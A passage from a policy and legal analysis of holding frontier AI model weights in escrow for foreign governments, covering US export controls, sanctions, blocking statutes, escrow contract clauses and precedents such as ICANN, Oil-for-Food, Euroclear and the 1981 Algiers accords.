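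After the GAO decision, the law firm Pillsbury warned that companies might be exposed for exports made while the rule was dormant, because the government has five years to bring a case. A foreign vault that received an American developer's closed weights in that period might be holding an unlicensed export. A prosecution seems unlikely, since Commerce had announced that it would not enforce the rule, but an escrow agent's lawyers would want to know the date of every deposit.

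No general American rule now applies specifically to weights. A developer can therefore deposit them abroad more easily than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed, but the beneficiary cannot look up in advance what might block a release. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained at the July hearing that the administration was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

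### The review of new models since June

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It lets developers give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, and officials help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. Just Security notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow this process.

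OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in late June at the government's request. By mid-July officials were deciding which companies and other organizations could use new frontier models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

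The administration completed a framework for these reviews in August but kept it secret. It reportedly exempts American open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). If so, a developer that published its weights would avoid a review that might apply to one that deposited a single encrypted copy with an escrow agent. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

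*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders could not tell whether it bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer might therefore sign an escrow agreement that conflicts with a promise it has already made to its own government. The beneficiary should ask the developer to state in the contract that it has made no such promise and to report any it makes later, and should treat a refusal to make this statement as a warning.

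### Three acts that may need a licence

Escrow involves at least three acts that American law treats separately: sending the weights to the vault, letting the escrow agent's staff handle them, and releasing them to the beneficiary. The table shows how the rules apply to an American developer and a British vault.

| Act | American legal term | With no special order | Under a letter like June's |
|---|---|---|---|
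| The developer sends readable weights to the vault | Export | Usually no licence | Licence needed |
| The developer sends encrypted weights and keeps the key | Not an export, if it meets the conditions | No licence | Probably no licence |
| A French engineer at the vault tests the weights | Deemed re-export | Usually no licence | Licence needed |
| The vault releases them to the British government | In-country transfer | Usually no licence | Licence needed |
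| The vault releases them to the Japanese government | Re-export | Usually no licence | Licence needed |

The exception for encrypted weights comes from a rule that Commerce adopted in 2016, mainly for cloud storage. Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad does not count as an export if the technology is encrypted from end to end to an approved standard, no third party can decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in countries such as China or Russia. A developer could use this rule to deposit a copy in a British vault, provided the agent did not have the key. Handing over the key later would count as exporting the weights, so the exception would not cover their release.

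The escrow agent's staff are a problem because export law can treat showing technology to a foreigner as sending it to that person's country. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that this can apply to employees, contractors and affiliates. An American agent could limit work on the deposit to American citizens and permanent residents. A British agent could hardly do that, and nearly all its staff would be foreign persons under the wording of the June letter. Its engineers would have to stop testing readable weights the day such a letter arrived, although the weights could stay in the vault.

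Storing the weights in a vault in the United States would avoid the need for the first licence and, with the right staff, the second. Releasing them, which is what the beneficiary cares about, would still require a licence.

The Commerce Department could also send a letter to the escrow agent instead of the developer. The June order shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users, which made the order hard to maintain and impossible to hide. A letter about a single deposit would inconvenience one foreign government and might never be reported in the press. A state that hesitated to cut off an ally's access to a model might therefore be more willing to block the backup.

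### Whether a licence could come with the deposit

A cautious government might ask the developer to get a licence for the release when it makes the deposit. In normal times there may be no licence to get, because Commerce usually returns applications when the law does not require a licence, and it does not issue licences to cover rules it might make later. An official letter confirming that no licence is needed would be useful, but it would reflect the law only on the day it was written.

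If a licence requirement already applied, the developer could name the escrow agent and the beneficiary in its application and describe the release conditions. Commerce might approve the application, particularly for a close ally. But American export licences normally last four years, and Commerce reserves the right to change, suspend or revoke them without notice. A developer with a new model every twelve weeks would also have to submit new applications, unless the licence covered a whole family of models.

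Blocking a release is procedurally easier than approving one. Commerce reviews licence applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and the process can take up to 90 days. According to Kessler, Commerce can issue an is-informed letter without the other departments' approval. It could therefore quickly block a release even after all four departments had approved it.

A licence would still be worth having because it would protect the developer and the escrow agent from prosecution for anything they did before the United States revoked it. It would also make a cut-off more awkward, because the United States would have to withdraw a promise made to a named ally for exactly this situation. An agreement between the two governments would be stronger, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated access guarantees. But if the United States were willing to promise not to block a release,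 the beneficiary could instead ask it to promise uninterrupted access to the model.

### American rules in a British or Swiss vault

American technology remains subject to American export rules after it leaves the country. If an escrow agent in Zurich gave an American model to the Japanese government, the United States would consider this a re-export and could forbid it, even if no American took part. The June letter also covered transfers within a country, so under American law a British agent could not have given Fable 5 to a British ministry, even within Britain.

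In April 2025 Microsoft offered European governments an arrangement close to escrow in case its services were cut off. It promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if needed to keep the services running. Storing the copies in Switzerland protects them from a search by American police, but the code is still subject to American export law, so an order like the one in June could also cover Microsoft's European partners.

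American officials cannot enter a Swiss vault to stop a release, but they can punish the firm afterwards. A wilful breach of export rules carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Commerce Department can also ban American companies from supplying a foreign firm, which would then struggle to buy ordinary software. Escode earns almost half its revenue in the United States, so it could lose far more than it would earn from a deposit. A small Swiss firm with no American customers would be harder to threaten, but it would be less likely to have the money and staff to protect frontier weights.

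Export controls also affect the beneficiary, because it needs American-designed chips to run the model. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-headquartered companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. A government in one of these countries could receive the weights and then be refused the chips. Any beneficiary should therefore buy the chips before it needs them.

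The country where the vault is located has its own export controls. British ministers can require a licence for an unlisted item by informing the exporter that the item may be used in weapons of mass destruction or for certain military purposes. If the vault is in Britain, a Japanese beneficiary could need permission from both the US and British governments, and the British government would be under pressure to refuse if the US had.

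### The export clauses in escrow contracts

Standard escrow contracts excuse the agent from duties that would break export control or sanctions law. Iron Mountain's form suspends the firm's duties while a law forbids the work. Under NCC Group's broader terms for testing deposits, the firm need not receive, hold, test or release a deposit if doing so would put it in breach or "potential breach" of export law, and it need not apply for a licence. A letter from its lawyers saying that the law was unclear might be enough to excuse it.

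Both clauses end the agent's duty to release the weights in the event the government bought escrow to cover. The agent would not owe damages, since it would not have broken its contract.

NCC Group's terms also require the developer and the client to guarantee jointly that the deposit is not subject to the export laws of any country involved and that, as far as they know, it is not expected to become so. Neither can safely promise this. Most unpublished American technology is subject to American export rules even when it does not need a licence, so the guarantee might be false from the start. A government client that pays for escrow because it fears an export ban can hardly say that it does not expect one. Because the guarantee is joint, NCC Group could claim its whole loss from the government even if the developer was more at fault.

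Better wording could limit the excuse to an actual prohibition, confirmed by an independent lawyer, and only for as long as the prohibition lasted. The agent would have to apply for a licence on the first day, appeal against a refusal and keep the deposit safe in the meantime. It would have no right to end the contract during that time.

A government might prefer to delete the clause that excuses the agent when a foreign law forbids release. Deleting it would have some effect under English law, because English courts normally excuse a party on this ground only if the contract has to be performed in the country whose law forbids it (*Ralli Brothers*, 1920). Handing over a disk in Manchester is performance in England, so Escode might have to pay damages if it withheld the disk to comply with US law.

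English courts would be less likely to enforce an escrow agreement if the parties had planned to break American law from the start. In *Regazzoni v Sethia* (1958), a seller had agreed to supply Indian jute bags that both sides knew were going to South Africa, in breach of an Indian export ban. The House of Lords refused to enforce the contract because English courts will not enforce agreements to do something in a friendly country that breaks its laws. They might also refuse to enforce an escrow agreement that openly committed the parties to breaching American export controls, particularly if the weights had to leave the United States unlawfully. An agreement that was lawful when signed, and that required the agent to seek a licence first, would be easier to defend.

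### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

Sanctions depend on who the customer is, regardless of the item. An American firm that could lawfully sell a model worldwide would still have to refuse to sell it to a sanctioned person, and might even have to refuse to store a disk for them. The US sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague have shown how technology companies respond.

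In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on people involved in the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. The first person sanctioned was the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, but that it never ceased or suspended its services to the court. It therefore does not dispute that Khan lost his Microsoft email. Its denial concerns the court as a whole, which was its customer and which the United States had not sanctioned. Microsoft did not say in its statement who decided to close the account. Commentators who cite the case as proof that Microsoft shut down the ICC are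 wrong, but the court was worried enough to start replacing Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product, as Handelsblatt reported in October 2025.

Sanctions could similarly disable part of an escrow agreement. If the United States sanctioned the only official whom a government had authorised to instruct the agent, the government would remain a lawful customer, but the agent could not act on that official's release request. Authorising an office with several deputies, instead of a named person, would make this weakness much harder to exploit.

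The sanctions later spread to some of the court's judges. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde in November 2025 that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his French hotel booking. He said European banks were closing accounts too. American law does not generally bind a European bank acting in Europe, but a bank that needs dollars has good reason to obey anyway. A European escrow agent with American customers would face the same choice.

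Sanctions can also affect allied governments. In October 2019 the United States sanctioned the defence and energy ministries of Turkey, a NATO member, over its military operation in Syria, and lifted the sanctions nine days later. An American escrow agent holding weights for the defence ministry might have had to freeze the deposit during those nine days, because American sanctions cover even a conditional interest in property. Whoever orders a freeze can also keep it in place for years, as the EU has with the Russian reserves at Euroclear.

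NCC Group's testing terms require both customers to guarantee that they are not under sanctions imposed by "any jurisdiction", and to tell the firm at once if that changes. This wording would include Russian and Chinese sanctions, so a Western defence ministry could breach the terms because Russia had blacklisted it, even though a Russian blacklisting gives the firm no legal reason to stop work in Manchester. The clause should cover only sanctions that bind the escrow agent.

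### Exemptions and general licences

Sanctions authorities often publish general licences, which let anyone carry out certain transactions without applying for permission. When the United States sanctioned the Turkish ministries, it gave companies about a month to wind down existing contracts. A similar licence would let an escrow agent close the account in an orderly way. But handing over a frontier model is not a normal part of winding down a contract, so a careful agent would ask for specific permission first. A general licence written in advance for escrowed weights would solve the problem, unless the government withdrew it.

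American sanctions law also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, so the president may not use emergency economic powers to block them. According to the Harvard Law Review, Fable and its outputs arguably qualify, and Legion LegalTech made the same argument in its lawsuit. No court has decided whether weights qualify. Even if they do, the exemption limits only sanctions, and the June letter relied on export law, which has no such limit. Export rules do exempt technology the developer has already published, which protects open-weight models but not a secret deposit.

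The export rules also have a standing exception for some items sent to the agencies of allied governments. A beneficiary could try to use it for weights, but Commerce can override such exceptions by letter. In its June letter, Commerce asked for an individual licence and made no exception for allies. It later exempted trusted partners, which shows that it can move quickly, but it chose the partners itself and began with American ones.

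### Blocking statutes

Some countries have blocking statutes, which forbid their companies to obey certain foreign sanctions or export controls. These laws could in theory require an escrow agent to release weights that the US government wanted it to keep. The most relevant precedent dates from 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies, including subsidiaries of American firms and companies that used American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline.

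Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to order several companies to ignore the ban, and France ordered an American subsidiary to deliver its compressors. A court in The Hague ordered another subsidiary to fulfil its contract because it did not accept that American law applied. The United States cut off American supplies to some of the companies that delivered, then lifted the ban in November, after about five months. So a determined host state can get goods delivered. But Britain and France had jobs to protect, and much of the equipment was made in Europe. If American weights were held for a third country, the United States would have a stronger claim and Britain would have less reason to resist it.

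The 1980 Act is still in force. British ministers could use it to forbid Escode from complying with an American export order that threatened British trading interests, but they could not protect Escode's American subsidiary from the consequences.

The EU's 1996 blocking statute applies only to the foreign laws on its list, which are mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The list does not include American export controls on AI. Supporters of the ICC asked the European Commission to add the American sanctions on the court, but the Commission did not add them in 2025. Switzerland has no equivalent law, so its neutrality alone would not oblige a Swiss escrow agent to defy an American order.

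Even for the listed laws, the EU's protection has limits. Deutsche Telekom ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions, and the bank sued. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a court could cancel such a termination, but had to weigh this against the losses the company might suffer. Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States, almost the same share as Escode. An escrow agent with that much American business could ask a European court to excuse it from obeying European law because its losses would be too great.

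A government that wants to rely on a blocking statute therefore needs an escrow agent with little American business, in a state willing to use the law on its behalf. It would do best to keep the vault in its own territory, where its own ministers could give the order. A Japanese government with a deposit in Manchester would have to persuade British ministers to expose a British company to American penalties for Japan's benefit.

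## Private firms that have held assets or data for governments

Private firms already hold software, data and money for public bodies. Usually no state objects when the firms hand these over, but a few firms have been caught between governments in open conflict.

| Case | What the holder kept | For whom | Position of the state with power over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, 2018 | Gambling software, if the plan went ahead | The state police | No objection to a release |
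| ICANN, since 2007 | Records of who owns internet domains | ICANN | No objection |
| Oil-for-Food, 1996–2003 | Iraq's oil revenue | The United Nations | Supported the scheme |
| Euroclear, since 2022 | Russian reserves | Russia's central bank | Ordered a freeze |
| Algiers settlement, 1981 | Frozen Iranian money | The United States and Iran | Agreed to the release |
| Amazon Bedrock | AI weights | Developers and their customers | Can order a cut-off |

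### Ordinary software escrow for public bodies

Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget published the state police's video gambling contract with IGT Global Solutions, a supplier of gambling systems. The attached Iron Mountain escrow form lists IGT as the depositor, but the beneficiary space is blank and the form is unsigned. The state clearly planned to use escrow, though the form does not prove that IGT ever deposited anything.

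Escrow works as well for the Louisiana police as it does for a bank, since no authority would have wanted to stop them from using the code if IGT had gone bankrupt. When American export law applies to a deposit, the form requires the beneficiary to certify in its request that the release would comply with that law. The police could have certified this truthfully, but a foreign government that requested weights after a cut-off order could not. Iron Mountain may reject an incomplete request, so the government's claim could fail before the developer had to object.

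A public body may sign a contract that names an escrow agent before the escrow terms are agreed. In a British government hosting contract, *Schedule 5.3*, published on Contracts Finder, names NCC Escrow International as the agent, but its annex of escrow terms is a single line. It requires the parties to agree the terms within 14 days of identifying any software to deposit. Until then, the government has no release conditions and no deposit.

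Leaving the escrow terms to be settled later may be good enough for business software, because a supplier that wants to keep its customer has good reason to settle them. A frontier AI developer might not be free to do so once its home state had restricted exports. A government buying access to a frontier model should therefore sign the terms and have the first deposit tested before it comes to depend on the model.

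The two contracts show that officials trust escrow firms with ordinary software. Neither is known to have led to a release, so they don't show how those firms perform when a public body makes a claim.

### The records behind internet domains

ICANN, a California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain name system, has used escrow much more heavily. Companies called registrars sell domain names to the public and keep records of their customers. If a registrar collapses and its records disappear, its customers may struggle to prove which names are theirs.

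When the American domain registrar RegisterFly collapsed in 2007, ICANN had to go to court to get its data before it could move about 850,000 domain names to another registrar. ICANN's contracts had required registrars to escrow their records since 2001, but ICANN had not enforced the rule. Later in 2007, it hired Iron Mountain as escrow agent for the whole industry.

Registrars now make deposits daily or weekly, depending on how many names they manage, according to Domain Incite, a trade news site. ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Program* lists five escrow agents. ICANN pays for deposits with DENIC Services, a German firm. Registrars that prefer one of the other four, three Chinese and one Russian, must pay for their own deposits.

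ICANN's escrow work passed from Iron Mountain to NCC Group when NCC Group bought Iron Mountain's escrow business in 2021. ICANN (2023) later announced that DENIC would be the only agent it paid for and that NCC Group would stop on 1 November 2024, which allowed more than 15 months for the move. ICANN is a rare example of a large escrow customer whose agent changed owners and that later moved its deposits to a different firm.

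Moving was easy because ICANN did not need the old agent's help. Each registrar could send its next deposit to DENIC. A developer could likewise send its next model's weights to a new agent, as long as its home state still allowed it.

ICANN also requires registries, the organisations that run domain endings such as ".com", to escrow their data. Escode still offers this service (*Registry Data Escrow*). Under ICANN's standard registry agreement, the escrow agent must check within 24 hours that each deposit is complete and in the right format, and report the result to ICANN. If ICANN notifies the agent that a registry's contract has ended, the agent must hand over the deposits within 24 hours, and the registry gets no chance to send contrary instructions.

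An undisputed release under the Iron Mountain form can take five weeks, but that delay comes from the contract, and an escrow firm could act faster under different terms. ICANN can insist on a fast release because a registry can't operate without its approval. ICANN also decides for itself whether the release condition has occurred. A government that is one customer among many has much less power over a frontier developer, and few developers would let a customer decide whether its own claim is valid.

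The automatic checks also audit deposits continuously, so ICANN learns quickly when one is missing or faulty. It can then publish a breach notice and eventually cancel the registrar's accreditation. ICANN has published criteria for approving escrow agents, but much less is public about how anyone tests the security of their vaults.

ICANN's procedure for failed registrars draws on records released from escrow, and ICANN has used it many times. In 2019, for example, ICANN moved about half a million domain names to CentralNic from AlpNames, a registrar in Gibraltar that had stopped responding.

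Leaked domain records would expose names and addresses, which is serious for the people concerned, but they would not give anyone a new way to attack hospitals, as stolen weights might. States have also had little reason to stop an escrow agent from releasing domain records. The Russian agent might become an exception. If the Russian government forbade it to hand over a deposit, the agent could not lawfully perform its contract with ICANN.

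### BNP Paribas and Iraq's oil money

In 1996, the United Nations arranged for a private bank to hold the proceeds of Iraq's oil sales. Sanctions had stopped Iraq from exporting oil since it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and Iraqi civilians were going hungry. The Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil again if the money went only to food, medicine and other approved purposes. Buyers had to pay the full price into an escrow account at the New York headquarters of Banque Nationale de Paris, now BNP Paribas, as the Swiss regulator FINMA (2005) describes.

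Politics affected the choice of bank. The Washington Times (2005) reported that an inquiry found senior UN officials had intervened to give BNP the contract, although the bank had come third of four finalists.

That inquiry, the Independent Inquiry Committee led by former US Federal Reserve head Paul Volcker, published its last main report in October 2005. *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* found that $64.2 billion went into the account. BNP also issued letters of credit for Iraq's purchases, which came to about $34.5 billion. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. The committee found nothing to criticise in how the bank received, managed or paid out the money. It estimated BNP's fees at $173 million, about 0.27 per cent of the deposits, and considered them fair.

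BNP's work for the companies buying the oil created a conflict of interest. Its agreement with the UN also allowed it to issue letters of credit to these companies, and BNP and its affiliates issued about 72 per cent of them, worth $45.7 billion. The UN wanted to know who was buying the oil, but the buyers often wanted to hide their identities.

In late 2000, Iraq began demanding secret surcharges, generally of 10 to 30 cents a barrel, paid outside the escrow account. Established oil traders could avoid a direct link to these payments by financing the purchase while a little-known company signed the contract. During the surcharge period, someone other than the named buyer financed at least three quarters of the letters of credit.

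BNP's Geneva office knew who many of the real buyers were, because they had asked it for the credit. It did not tell the UN or BNP's own New York office, which ran the escrow account. In one case, Iraq had allocated nine million barrels jointly to Russia's Communist Party and a Russian trade council called ACTEC. The UN's records showed ACTEC as the party behind all three letters of credit, but the trading company Glencore had ordered two of them and had told the bank not to reveal its name for one.

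The bank said that such requests were routine in the oil trade, that Swiss secrecy law might have prevented disclosure, and that a UN committee had already approved the buyers. The inquiry accepted that the clients had asked for secrecy but did not accept this as an excuse. Swiss law did not stop the Geneva office from telling its parent company, and the bank could have asked its clients for permission to tell the UN. It later asked clients for waivers so that its staff could speak to the inquiry.

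BNP also argued that banks don't generally owe their customers a fiduciary duty. The Independent Inquiry Committee did not need to settle that question, because the contract incorporated the Security Council's resolution, which required transparency. This supports writing specific duties into an escrow agreement. But the same contract had created the conflict by allowing the bank to serve the buyers.

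Iraq collected about $229 million in surcharges, of which more than $10 million passed through accounts at BNP. The inquiry found no evidence that the bank knew of or approved the payments, but it appears not to have stopped any of them. The head of BNP Paribas in North America later conceded "avoidable errors" to the US Congress, according to the ICC (2005), an international business organisation.

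The UN also had trouble getting information about its own account. In The New York Sun's *BNP Said Not Cooperating Fully in Probe*, Volcker called the bank "cooperative up to a point" and said the UN was entitled to the records as the bank's client. A government that deposits weights should have a contractual right to inspect the vault's records at any time, since an agent under suspicion may not volunteer them.

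An escrow agent for weights could easily face the same conflict as BNP if it were free to do other business with the developer, as it is under Escrow London's template. The agent could then learn something the government would want to know, such as the developer's plan to withdraw a model, but have a duty to the developer to keep it confidential.

BNP's legal position, though, was much easier than that of an agent holding weights, because the Security Council had authorised the account and the United States, where the bank kept it, supported the scheme. Individual states could still delay payments, since any member of the committee that approved Iraq's purchases could put a contract on hold. By 2002, holds, mostly from the United States, affected about $5 billion of goods. BNP had no part in those disputes and paid only when the UN approved, much as an escrow agent would wait for a ruling.

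### Euroclear and the Russian reserves

Euroclear, a company in Brussels, holds bonds and shares for banks, funds and central banks around the world. Russia's central bank was a client when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The EU then forbade transactions with the central bank's reserves, so Euroclear could no longer give it access to them.

When frozen bonds mature, the cash stays with Euroclear. At the end of June 2026, sanctioned Russian assets made up €202 billion of its banking arm's €241 billion balance sheet, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026). The Russian journalist Мамаев (2026) reported in *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* that these assets had reached €204 billion by the end of September.

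Euroclear did not resist the freeze, and its *Results for the first quarter ending 31 March 2026* (2026) describes applying international sanctions as "a key obligation". Any regulated European firm would probably do the same, and a government that deposits weights should expect this of its escrow agent.

The freeze also earns money for the authorities that imposed it. Euroclear reinvests the cash, and by mid-2026 it had paid about €6.6 billion of the profits to the EU, which uses them to support Ukraine. Belga's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* (2026) reports that Euroclear kept about €335 million as operating profit at the start of the year and paid €270 million of that in Belgian tax. Frozen weights would earn nothing, so a state would have no financial reason to prolong a freeze on them, though it might have other reasons.

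In 2025 EU leaders considered using the frozen money itself to help Ukraine. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, opposed this, the EU chose to borrow €90 billion jointly instead, and Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, welcomed that decision, according to Belga's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls*. In December 2025 the EU also stopped requiring the freeze to be renewed every six months, so it now has no fixed end date.

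In November 2026 Urbain was still warning that no amount of capital would allow Euroclear to survive confiscation of the Russian assets, and that Belgian taxpayers might have to help because their state is a shareholder, according to Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026). Euroclear has about €9.2 billion of core capital, less than 5 per cent of the Russian assets it holds. She also said that international investors had begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law.

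A custodian's concern for its reputation can therefore help even a very unpopular client. Euroclear had strong commercial reasons to oppose confiscation, its home state also opposed it, and Russia has kept its claim to the money. But concern for reputation did not prevent the freeze, and a freeze alone would defeat the purpose of escrowing weights. Money is still useful after being frozen for years, whereas a model frozen in February 2022 would predate ChatGPT and be long outdated.

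Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow to recover its loss, claiming about €200 billion. It won on 15 May 2026, and a Russian court rejected Euroclear's appeal on 16 July. Euroclear does not recognise the Russian courts' jurisdiction, and EU law does not recognise their judgments in such cases. The central bank could still try to enforce the judgment in a country outside the EU where Euroclear has assets.

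A week later, on 23 July, new EU sanctions rules let European courts forbid claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU, according to Kommersant's *Echos* (2026). Russia's central bank suspects that Euroclear helped to write the rules. On 3 November the bank's lawyers told a Brussels court that "miraculous changes" had appeared in the regulation, and asked for a bailiff to seize documents from Euroclear's headquarters, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026).

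Whatever the Brussels court decides, a beneficiary of escrowed weights could face a similar obstacle. It might win a judgment against the escrow agent in its own courts, but the agent's home state could then pass a law blocking enforcement, in effect protecting the firm from the consequences of obeying that state's orders. But Russia's central bank can still argue its case before a Belgian judge more than four years after the freeze began, and an allied government could expect at least the same chance to be heard.

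Sanctions and Russia's countermeasures directly cost Euroclear €146 million in the first half of 2026, roughly four times what Escode earns in a year. Euroclear still made an adjusted net profit of €676 million in those six months. A small escrow agent in a similar dispute might run out of money before a court ruled, even if it was in the right.

An ally under an export order would in one respect be better off than Russia, because the EU froze Russia's reserves in response to a war, while the June 2026 order against Anthropic was not aimed at any particular country and soon ended. The Russian case is therefore better evidence of whether a custodian will obey its home state than of how long an ally's deposit might stay frozen.

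### The central banks of the 1981 settlement

The United States and Iran used central banks for their 1981 escrow arrangement. Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets. Fourteen months after the seizure, Iran still held 52 Americans. Iran would not free them until it was sure of getting the money, and the United States would not release the money until they were free.

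Algeria, the mediator, announced the solution on 19 January 1981 in declarations that both states accepted. The next day the United States moved $7.955 billion to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once the Algerian government certified that all 52 hostages had left Iran, Algeria's central bank told the Bank of England to pay. About $3.67 billion went to repay loans that banks had made to Iran, and $1.42 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed bank debts. Iran received the remaining $2.87 billion.

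This arrangement split an escrow agent's work between two countries. Algeria, which was acceptable to Iran because of its good relations with the new government in Tehran, decided whether the release condition had been met. The Bank of England held the money but made no judgment about the hostages. The United States had reason to trust a British institution, and Iran had some protection because the Bank took its instructions from Algeria.

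A subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held a separate account for the remaining claims. The account began with $1 billion of Iranian money and paid American companies and citizens who won cases at a new tribunal in The Hague. Iran promised to refill it whenever it fell below $500 million, but stopped doing so in the 1990s, and in 2000 the tribunal ruled that Iran had broken its promise. American claimants have still received more than $2.5 billion in total. The arrangement worked for the first $1 billion because the money was already in the account, but the later refills depended on Iran's willingness to pay.

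Central banks had advantages that a commercial escrow agent lacks. No private equity firm could buy them, they were in no danger of bankruptcy, and foreign courts are generally slow to interfere with their property. The release condition was also unusually clear because anyone could see whether 52 people had boarded a plane. A developer and a government, by contrast, might disagree about whether a degraded service counts as a cut-off.

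The deal worked mainly because the state that had frozen the money agreed to release it. President Carter ordered American banks to transfer the Iranian assets, and the Supreme Court upheld the settlement that July. Without those orders, the banks would have broken American law by moving the money. The United States also got its hostages back at the moment it paid. An AI cut-off would differ on both points, even if a central bank replaced Escode as the escrow agent. The state that ordered the cut-off would oppose releasing the weights, and the beneficiary would normally have nothing comparable to the hostages to offer in return.

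### Cloud companies as holders of weights

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have more experience holding frontier weights than any escrow firm. They keep copies of other companies' models and run them for customers, including governments.

Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for running AI models, describes how it separates model developers from customers. In every region where Bedrock operates, Amazon keeps one "model deployment account" for each developer. After a developer delivers its model, Amazon copies the software into that account. Only Amazon's Bedrock team controls the account, and the developer has no access to it, so the developer cannot see customers' prompts, the model's answers or Bedrock's logs. As with any API, customers never receive the weights.

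This design meets several of a government's needs better than ordinary escrow. The deposit is complete, because Amazon could not run the model otherwise, and customers test it every day by using it. Amazon already has the chips and engineers that Escode would need to obtain. Its yearly revenue is more than $700 billion, so it could also pay a very large claim if its contract made it liable.

But Bedrock mainly keeps the developer and the customer apart. Both must trust Amazon, which controls the machines. No event entitles a customer to receive the weights, and the developer can withdraw a model from sale. During the June 2026 cut-off, the copies in other companies' data centres did not let foreign governments keep using Anthropic's models.

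Amazon would also be a poor neutral party. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, sells its own models, and runs secret and top-secret clouds for the US government. Its researchers wrote the report that led to the June order. They may have been right to report what they found, but a government would hardly want an escrow agent whose work could cause the cut-off.

The cloud companies know that foreign governments worry about this. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, with German subsidiaries and staff who live in the EU. Amazon says these staff can access a copy of the source code they would need to keep the service running if they lost contact with the rest of the company. The copy would help if a cable broke or support from Seattle suddenly stopped, but it would help less against an American order, which could cover this code just as it could cover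 Microsoft's backup copies in Switzerland.

Google offers its Gemini models on machines in a customer's own building, including a version with no internet connection. When Google made the product generally available in August 2025, customers included Singaporean government agencies. This is probably the closest any foreign government has publicly come to having a leading American company's weights on its own territory. The agencies can use the model, but the hardware is meant to stop them from reading or copying the weights.

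Such a machine might keep working through a cut-off, because it has no outside connection through which anyone could switch it off remotely. But Google would have to stop sending updates and repairs, and the model would slowly become outdated. The government would also need to know whether the software stops when its licence expires. If it does, Google could comply with an American order by not renewing the licence. These details could matter more to a government than where the disk is kept.

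There is therefore little doubt that private firms are competent, provided they are large enough. BNP handled more than $64 billion without losing track of it, escrow agents release domain records at short notice, and Amazon runs other companies' models at very large scale. Their independence is much less certain. No private custodian is publicly known to have handed a foreign state something that the custodian's own government had ordered it to withhold. Euroclear openly followed such an order, and Crypto AG secretly served foreign intelligence agencies. A firm with little American business might behave differently if its own government supported the release, but no government is known to have entrusted frontier weights to such a firm.

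## Ways to rely less on a single escrow agent

A beneficiary should assume that its escrow agent will obey its home government, but it can arrange the escrow to limit the harm from any one firm's obedience, dishonesty or bankruptcy. The options range from the smallest change, a better contract, to the largest, a treaty.

### A rewritten contract

A redrafted contract would make loss of the service a release condition, give an expert 14 days to settle disputes, forbid the escrow agent to erase the deposit when the contract ends, and let the government veto a new owner. Suppliers do sign unusual terms when governments are worried enough. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) report in *One year on* that the promise is now legally binding in the company's contracts with European national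 governments and the European Commission. A beneficiary could ask an escrow agent for the same promise about orders to freeze or hand over the weights, but the beneficiary would probably have to pay the legal costs. Microsoft sued the US executive branch four times during Barack Obama's presidency, and a firm of Escode's size could hardly afford to do that for one customer.

A government should not copy Microsoft's wording exactly. The company promises to fight an order but not to keep the service running during the case. The June 2026 cut-off, for example, ended before any court had ruled on it. Microsoft also offers its European partners the backup code in Switzerland only if a court requires it to suspend services, but the June order was a letter from the Commerce Secretary. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel describe a new partnership with the German company Delos Cloud for use in a crisis, but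 they don't mention the Swiss copies, so it is unclear whether Microsoft has put any code in Switzerland.

Better drafting of the escrow contract does not fix the most serious defects. The state that orders a cut-off is not a party to the contract and can make the release a crime. The agent could still copy the weights in secret or let a thief take them, and would have too little money to pay for the loss. Anyone who wanted to get the weights early or stop their release would still need to bribe, buy, hack or threaten only one firm.

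### Splitting the key

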